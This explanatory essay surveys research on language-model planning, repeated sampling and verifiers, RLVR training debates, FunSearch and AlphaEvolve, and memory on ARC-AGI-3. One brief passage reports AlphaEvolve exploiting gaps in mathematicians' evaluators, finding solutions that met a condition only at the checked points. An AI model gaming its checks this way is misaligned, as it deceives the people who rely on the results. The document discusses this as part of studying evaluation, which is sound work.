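Doing either part of the goal first blocks the other. Putting A on B first means taking it off again to move B, and putting B on C first leaves A under both.

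*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) turned tasks of this kind into a benchmark for language models. Most claims that LLMs could plan had rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or recalling text from its training data. PlanBench's most used test set, Blocksworld, has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A program called VAL marks the answers by checking each plan against the formal rules and reporting any action whose preconditions don't hold. VAL needs the rules but not the answer, so unlike an oracle verifier, it could also work in real use.

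PlanBench also has a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under misleading names. Lifting one block off another becomes "feast", putting a block on the table becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The first step of the plan above would read "feast object c from object a". The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, because it doesn't use the words' meanings. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and one of the 600 disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it still solved only 10% of the disguised problems when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

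### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati's group concluded from such results that LLMs retrieve something resembling a plan instead of constructing one. The group says planning requires knowing what actions exist and what they do, and then putting them in a sequence that handles interference between goals. They think LLMs are good at the first part and that people mistake it for the second. For example, a model can write a wedding plan that looks sensible, and nobody notices the conflicts because nobody follows it exactly. The models did better when the group removed the interactions between actions from its test problems. With the interactions left in, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average across several kinds of task.

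They also argued that LLMs can't check plans. Checking is often easier than solving, but they saw no reason this should help a system that works by retrieval. When GPT-4 was asked to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color, criticizing its own answers made its results worse, because it rejected correct colorings it had already found.

The LLM-Modulo system they propose instead works as a loop:

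1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step, which may use the LLM again, puts the plan into the format each critic needs.
3. The critics examine it. "Hard" critics such as VAL test whether it is correct, while "soft" critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be LLMs.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise the critics report what is wrong, in as much or as little detail as they can.
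5. A controller combines their reports into a new prompt, and the LLM tries again.

In the example above, the LLM might begin by picking up A. VAL would report that A isn't clear, and the next prompt would include that error. People help write the rules once for each kind of task and help specify each problem. They don't take part in the loop because their repeated prompting could supply the reasoning, as Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns.

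*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the group's early experiments, in which feedback from VAL raised GPT-4's success rate to 82% on a subset of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. The rate reached 70% in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports a separate test on 100 Blocksworld problems, of which GPT-4 solved 88 with VAL as its critic and fewer when it criticized itself. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Mystery Blocksworld result shows how much the loop depends on the LLM, because GPT-4 rarely proposed a plan there that VAL could accept.

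### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When random strings replaced the misleading words, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none.

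On 110 larger problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, the model's score fell to about 24%. When problems included a condition that no plan could satisfy, the model identified the task as impossible in 27% of cases and produced a full plan in 54%.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put the same model into the LLM-Modulo loop. Its score on the 110 larger problems rose to 98.2% within seven rounds. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. The smaller, weaker o1-mini gained far less on the larger block problems, rising from 0.9% to 10%, although VAL checked its plans just as reliably.

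Both were poor value for problems a conventional planner could solve. The loop cost $139 for the 110 problems. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved every problem in the standard block and delivery tests, taking about an eighth of a second on each with a personal computer. The gap had not closed by mid-2025. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), the two best of nine models solved 63.4% of problems across several domains, with Fast Downward as the baseline.

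### 360 new tasks without tools

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested later models on much harder problems. They took eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, delivering passengers by elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. They generated 45 new tasks of each kind so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's usual set.

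Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL only scored the final answers, and the models never saw its reports. The unit tested was therefore a bare model with a reasoning trace, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each task. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with random strings as names:

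| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

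Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is narrow and uneven. It solved 44 of the sandwich tasks, against 31 for the best planner, but only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, against 34. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The time and memory limits also matter, since the planners ran on a single processor core and the models on large clusters of chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that the models used orders of magnitude more energy, and that this could be decisive in practice.

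They state two further limits. First, they accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and the models can't guarantee it. Conventional planners remain well ahead at this. Second, random names didn't always disguise the task. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure. For instance, it identified Sokoban from the way things moved on a grid. It may have remembered useful strategies for those four domains.

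With random names, however, Gemini lost seven tasks both in the four domains it never recognized (from 141 to 134) and in the four it did (from 104 to 97). If recognition explained the result, it should have done much worse with random names in the domains it never recognized. It is therefore hard to attribute the high score to recalling familiar puzzles, though a model may still use a remembered strategy without naming the puzzle in its trace.

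### Corridors that test counting

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) came to a much more negative conclusion. It reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long. The models had no tools and had to return exactly the right number of moves. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

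Monti and colleagues' own analysis points to a simpler cause. Each corridor was a drawing made of typed characters, with a row of # signs for each wall, and the models often miscounted its length. A corridor has no alternatives to weigh up and no goals that interfere with each other, so it leaves out most of what makes planning difficult. Corrêa and colleagues' tasks named every object and location in PDDL, so the models didn't need to count characters. The two studies also used different models, apart from R1, and Monti and colleagues limited each answer and its trace to 32,768 tokens. Their result is good evidence that these models lose count in long rows of identical symbols. It doesn't show a general limit on the length of plans, since models in the other study produced valid plans of several hundred steps.

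They then gave GPT-5-mini outside help, which raised its accuracy only modestly. The model wrote the corridor down as a PDDL problem, one program checked that the problem was well formed, and a conventional planner solved it. They call this setup LLM-Modulo too, but Kambhampati and colleagues had explicitly distinguished their loop from such arrangements, in which the LLM is only a translator. In 320 runs the model made seven syntax errors, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner then returned a perfect solution for that incorrect corridor, and nothing in the harness compared the description with the original drawing. A few lines of code that measured the drawing could have prevented many of these errors.

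### A scratchpad that rarely helped

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested a harness that stores the model's work but doesn't check it. The tests used eight types of planning question, 130 of each, from a benchmark on which most models had scored below 65% (Kokel 2026, *ACPBench Hard*). Some questions are local, such as which actions are possible now. Others concern everything that could ever happen, such as whether any sequence of actions can make a fact true.

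The models answered directly, with a written reasoning trace, or inside a coding agent called OpenCode. In the agent they could read and write files, and had to keep lists of situations still to explore, situations already visited, dead ends and possible answers, as a conventional search program does. Seven of the eight models that could operate the agent were no more accurate overall with these files than with a reasoning trace. The models often finished with incomplete lists or wrong answers after several rounds of bookkeeping, which suggests that maintaining the files was an extra burden.

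In a follow-up experiment, Qwen3.5 27B, the model studied most closely, was better at using the results of a search than at setting one up. On questions about which facts can become true, it scored 56.9% with a reasoning trace and 70.0% with a complete and correct list of reachable situations in the prompt. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly in the program. Whenever its program produced a correct list, it answered correctly.

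Huang and colleagues conclude that planning draws on two abilities. The local one improved with larger models and longer traces, but the one that requires surveying all possibilities hardly did. They tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, and say that larger proprietary models might behave differently. The finding is also compatible with Gemini's results because Corrêa and colleagues counted only the plans that models found. One valid plan shows that a goal can be reached, but showing that it can't be reached requires ruling out every plan. Their score doesn't measure that second skill, at which o1-preview had done badly. VAL can't show that a goal is unreachable either, since it only checks plans that someone proposes.

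The scratchpad and the LLM-Modulo loop are both harnesses. The scratchpad mostly gave the model somewhere to write, which a reasoning trace already provides, whereas the loop gave it information it didn't have, from the plan validator VAL.

### Are reasoning models outside the original claim?

Kambhampati's group has a reply to results like Corrêa and colleagues'. When it tested o1, it adopted OpenAI's view that o1 was a new kind of system and called it a large reasoning model, or LRM. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". On this account, o1's success doesn't refute the claim that LLMs can't plan, because that claim was about earlier models.

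This has some merit. The group drew the distinction in its first paper on o1, and its earlier evidence had come from models without long traces. GPT-4.1, a later model that also lacks them, solved 20 of the 360 new tasks and none with random names. OpenAI kept o1's design secret, but the group guessed that o1 might search through many possible traces before answering, which would make it more than a bare model.

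But the original statement was that "auto-regressive LLMs" can't plan "by themselves", and the main theoretical reason was that they spend constant time on each token. Neither the statement nor the reason excludes a model because of how it was trained. DeepSeek's published design for R1 involves no such search. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025), a paper by the same group, says that the architecture of a model trained this way is "still the same as that of any other LLM" and that R1 produces every token just as a standard LLM would. So R1 is an autoregressive LLM by the group's own description, and it solved 97% of the 600 Blocksworld problems in the group's tests and 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks.

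The 2025 paper makes a better defense by arguing that outside checking has moved into training. R1's developers had the model attempt many problems whose answers a program could verify, and adjusted its weights to favor the successful attempts. The paper calls this "train time LLM-Modulo" and says the process gradually compiles reasoning into retrieval. The verifier is absent during the test, but its checks during training helped shape the model.

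Two smaller studies show the benefits and limits of such earlier help. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used a verifier to find a model's first mistake in each of 60 practice problems and added the corrections to its prompt. On new problems in the same small grid, DeepSeek V3 then reached the goal 89% of the time with no verifier present, compared with 45% for the best alternative. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on plans from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two unfamiliar domains, even after further training with VAL's verdicts as a reward.

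The small model fits the skeptics' description of retrieval well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't, at least by the test the group proposed. Kambhampati and colleagues took the collapse under disguised names as a sign of retrieval, and Gemini lost less than 6% of its solved tasks when the names became random. Help during training also doesn't mean that a model isn't planning "by itself". All LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so by that standard no LLM could do anything by itself. The group's 2024 statement, as worded, is therefore no longer true of the strongest bare models, if planning means finding valid plans for a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

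The group often used "planning" in a stricter sense, to mean producing plans that are guaranteed to be correct. No model in these tests offers that guarantee. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and someone who had only its answers would still need a checker such as VAL to know which plans are correct.

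## Repeated sampling and checkers that know the answer

Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each planning task. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so another attempt at the same task may turn out differently. A hundred attempts may include a correct one even if most fail, but that helps only if someone can tell which one is correct.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers summarize repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. They generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and ask what would happen if someone drew k of the n answers at random. There are C(n,k) ways to draw k things from n, and in C(n−c,k) of them every answer is wrong. For each problem, therefore,

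pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 98/100, or 2%. For ten answers, the fraction simplifies to (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), which is 80.9%, so pass@10 is 19.1%. Pass@100 is 100%, although 98 of the answers are wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They point out that this measure, pass@k, is equivalent to having an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k answers. They also tried selecting answers without an oracle, using a further-trained version of Codex. That version solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. Choosing the answer out of 100 that the model rated most probable raised this to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the tests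 raised it to 77.5%.

An oracle verifier can make even random guessing look like knowledge. Someone who guesses at a four-option question is right 25% of the time. Ten independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so with an oracle verifier the guesser succeeds 94.4% of the time. Without the verifier, the guesser has to choose one of the ten guesses to submit and still scores 25% on average.

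### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repeated sampling, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from now long-outdated models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

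Each of those attempts was a complete run inside a harness for finding and editing files, so the score measures a scaffolded system. The tests used to identify successes included some that developers had written along with the real fix. A programmer facing an unsolved problem wouldn't have those tests, which makes them an oracle verifier.

Brown and colleagues also measured how much of the gain remains without a checker that knows the answer. Llama 3 8B answered 82.9% of the MATH problems correctly at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. When they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers, the best method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A vote can't select a right answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries, because a more common wrong answer will get more votes.

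Some of those rare successes were probably luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. No Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had seen too little code. Another reason is probably that many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which are easier to guess than a program that passes a series of tests.

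Llama's correct answers on easier problems seem to come mostly from valid reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its reasoning traces that had led to correct answers on school word problems, and found over 90% of them valid. They also found that the answer key was wrong for one problem. Llama 3 70B never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only problem it was marked as failing. The smaller model did give it and was marked correct.

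### Checkers that don't need the answer

Many useful verifiers work without an answer key, but they check different things:

| Verifier | What people must supply | What its acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or hidden tests (an oracle verifier) | The answer, or tests based on it | The answer matches the key or passes the tests |
| Compiler | The rules of the programming language | The program is well formed, though it may do the wrong thing |
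| Tests written in advance | Sample inputs and the correct outputs | The program works on those samples |
| Plan validator, such as VAL | The actions, the starting situation and the goal | The plan works if that description is accurate |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | A formal statement of the theorem | The proof is correct, though the formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Another language model | Instructions for judging | The other model found no fault |

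The same kind of test can fall into two rows. Tests that a programmer writes before asking for the code are available in real use, but a benchmark's hidden tests are not. The LLM-Modulo loop relies on a plan validator, and the machine-checked proofs of 2026 rely on a proof checker. Some researchers call proof checkers oracles too, because they never accept a wrong proof. But a proof checker doesn't need to be given a correct proof beforehand, which makes it useful for open problems.

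Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of programming contest problems, 35 of the 122 they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. More sampling can make up for wrong rejections, since a later correct answer may pass, but not for a checker that accepts wrong answers.

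### Why more sampling can't repair a bad check

Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and its verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier accepts all 200 right ones and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only 67% of the answers it accepts are right. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the verifier will accept one, but the first one it accepts still has only a 67% chance of being right.

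In general, if the model is right with probability p and the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is p/(p + (1 − p)f). On a harder problem, where the model is right 0.1% of the time, only 9% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be right. For 99% of accepted answers to be right in the first example, the verifier could accept at most about one in 4,850 wrong answers.

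Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first published as "Inference Scaling fLaws". They took programs that passed a benchmark's original tests and ran them on a much larger set of tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program turned decimals into whole numbers first, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

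Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, even unlimited sampling couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o. The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero.

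*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than wrong answers from weaker ones. This is compatible with the earlier result. If a strong model is right half the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 95% of its accepted answers are right. The verifier accepts wrong answers at five times the rate in the first example, but the model produces far fewer of them.

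Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the first example, an independent checker with the same error rate would raise the share of right answers from 67% to 99.5%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that using more language models as judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

Searching harder for answers that a trained verifier scores highly can also make results worse. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search that always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions can accumulate the verifier's mistakes. The paper's method uses the scores only to make some steps more likely than others, develops several solutions separately, and takes a vote at the end. In tests, all with small models, it was more accurate on average than the alternatives.

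### Self-correction with the answer key

An experiment meant to test the model alone can also inadvertently include an oracle verifier. Several early papers reported that models improved when they reviewed and corrected their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing a right first answer to a wrong one.

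On school word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answer key, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

The gain on the multiple-choice test needn't involve any correction. Each question has five options, so someone who learned that an answer was wrong, crossed it out and guessed again, up to twice, would fix half of the mistakes and reach 87.9%.

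Another method had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. After two rounds and nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on the word problems, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. Debate had looked effective only when compared with methods that used fewer responses.

These results are from 2023 models that weren't trained to check long reasoning traces, so they don't show that current models can't correct themselves. They do show that a fair test of self-correction has to leave out any checker that knows the answer.

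### Do base models already know how?

R1's developers trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Many other reasoning models learned to write long traces in the same way. The model before this training is called the base model. Both the base model and the trained model are bare models in the sense used so far.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models before and after RLVR to test whether the training teaches them anything new. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at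 128 attempts.

The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved, given enough tries. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't take it beyond the base model's abilities. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

The researchers knew that a base model might reach correct answers by guessing, so they read its reasoning themselves for the hardest school problems it ever solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and for five of six from a harder competition. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a correct answer is nearly impossible. Their evidence that base models would naturally write the trained models' solutions is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

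### The replies

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) criticized pass@k itself in *Beyond Pass@k*. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, the base model got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. But random guessing among the 30 answers would have a 99.4% chance of getting a question right within 150 attempts. They propose counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in some minimum share of attempts. On a harder version of these questions, the base model's lead largely disappeared once the required share reached 2.5%.

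Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning and could make mistakes. But any bad reasoning it accepted probably helped the base model, so that kind of mistake doesn't explain the trained model's lead.

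Others argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer and reported that their model found strategies the base model couldn't reach even with extensive sampling. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the training widened the range of logic puzzles models could solve. Such puzzles were probably rare in the models' earlier training data. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while its pass@1 kept rising.

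Many of the reported crossovers are small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, training raised one model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) tested whether such crossovers were more than chance. Of nine public models tested with ordinary length limits, only one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. The length limits also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer responses and reach the limit more often.

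With more room and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models fell behind their base model, but two larger ones didn't. Chen Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Training improved the model on most hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model gave the same wrong answer every time, which caused the whole loss at large k.

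*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise found that training makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but that losses on other problems hide this gain in the total. How much training adds is still disputed. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their versions before that training, which already wrote long traces. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Shan Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

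Yue and colleagues were therefore largely right about ordinary RLVR on small and medium-sized models, but wrong if their conclusion means that such training can never add anything. Training with outside help can also improve both pass@1 and pass@256, as it did in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), where a teacher guided the model on problems near or beyond its limit.

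### Two meanings of "the model can do it"

Much of this dispute is about what it means to say that a model "can" solve a problem. Yue and colleagues require at least one success in a realistic number of attempts. Dragoi and colleagues require the model to succeed reasonably often, and Wen and colleagues require it to reach the correct answer through correct reasoning.

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Someone with a reliable checker would prefer the first model, though someone who needs to know in advance which kinds of problem to trust it with might prefer the second.

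The first meaning is trivial if the number of attempts is unlimited, since a model that gives every possible text some chance will eventually write any solution. With a realistic limit, the result depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance. A score of zero after 256 attempts could therefore mean either that the model can't solve the problem or that it rarely does.

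Yue and colleagues' result complicates claims about limits by both skeptics and enthusiasts. Skeptics can cite it to argue that reasoning models learned little that was new, but it also means that the base models could already solve those problems, in the same sense of "can", even though their ordinary test scores suggested otherwise.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Rare successes are most valuable when nobody knows the answer but a program can recognize a good one. Google DeepMind used FunSearch, which it presented in *Nature* in December 2023, on a problem of this kind related to the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. Mathematicians want to know how large such a collection can be when cards have more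 features.

With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection had 496. FunSearch used a human-written program that adds cards one at a time, in order of a score, and skips any card that would complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the scores. An evaluator ran each version of the function and measured the size of the resulting collection, and the harness put the best versions into later prompts for the model to improve. After on the order of a million samples, FunSearch found a collection of 512.

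A computer can easily check that record. The 512 cards form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one third card would complete a set. The computer only has to confirm that none of those third cards is in the collection. Like VAL, the evaluator could do its job from the rules alone, without being given the answer.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method from one short function to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

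People still have to supply the evaluator, and its quality limits the result. Anyone can check the matrix method exactly with algebra, but a simulated data center is a good guide only to the extent that it resembles the real one. When the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited gaps in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. For example, if an evaluator checked a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve could find a solution that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere.

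## Memory experiments on ARC-AGI-3

FunSearch's harness stored the best programs and put them into later prompts, but the language model itself never changed. People disagree about whether this kind of stored memory can replace learning. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games without instructions, provides unusually direct evidence because OpenAI and ARC Prize ran the same models on the same games with different kinds of memory.

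### Four things called memory

Suppose a model playing an unfamiliar game finds that stepping on a blue tile removes a wall. Fifty moves later, the model could still have this information in any of four forms.

If the record of the game is still in the model's context, the model can compare the picture before the step with the one after it and work out again what the tile does. It can do this until the harness removes old text to make room.

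The model may also have written a note, such as "blue tile removes wall", which the harness carries forward. A note takes up little space, but it contains only the details the model selected. If the wall disappeared for some other reason, the note is wrong, and the pictures that would show this may be gone.

The harness may have retained the model's reasoning. Before moving, the model probably considered several explanations in a reasoning trace and planned to try a yellow tile next. AI companies often hide these traces from customers, and some harnesses delete them after each reply. Retained reasoning is still text in the context, but the model doesn't have to choose which parts to save.

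Finally, further training could change the model's weights. The model could then use the discovery about blue tiles even with an empty context, just as it can name the capital of France. The other three kinds of memory leave the weights unchanged, so the discovery is lost once the text is gone.

### The argument from continual learning

In his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued that text is a poor substitute for the kind of learning people do at work. He wrote that employees are useful largely because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. A language model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who has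 never played. Students would not learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel agreed that models learn within a session and said they can become quite useful partway through. But what they learn is gone when the session ends, and he doubted that a summary could preserve it. He had seen Claude Code undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary produced by compaction left out the reason for it.

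By definition, a network with frozen weights doesn't change through use. This argument also depends on the prediction that stored text can't substitute for changes to the weights, which experiments can test.

In November 2026, Patel greatly shortened his forecasts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress isn't a direct answer to his 2025 argument, because a mathematical problem is much easier to state in a prompt than everything an employee has learned about a workplace.

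### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable objects to make general knowledge less useful. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

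Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and a model needs a, the model earns (h/a)² for the level. For example, a model that needs 20 actions when the baseline is 10 earns 25%. Reasoning and tool calls that don't change the game don't count as actions. ARC Prize squares the ratio to give little credit to a model that tries everything until something works. The report says that official runs stop at five times the baseline, so a model earns at least 4% for any level it completes and nothing for a level it hasn't completed by then.

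Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last one makes up a third of the score and the first one a fifteenth. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. A model that completes all five levels with 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline scores about the same, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model got stuck or used too many actions.

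A score of 100% is also a higher standard than it sounds. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although it had narrowly beaten conventional planners on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks. Those tasks listed the possible actions and the goal, which a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover.

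### How the official harness lost information

These scores looked like evidence of a basic weakness in the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalous" for a model so good at other things.

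OpenAI examined some of Sol's runs and also saw it think for a long time about each move and make little progress. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to the official harness, which lost information in two ways.

After each action, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning. Sol could see its earlier moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

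The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 grids fit. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, so even a model that played it as efficiently as a person would have lost the first grids from its context before finishing.

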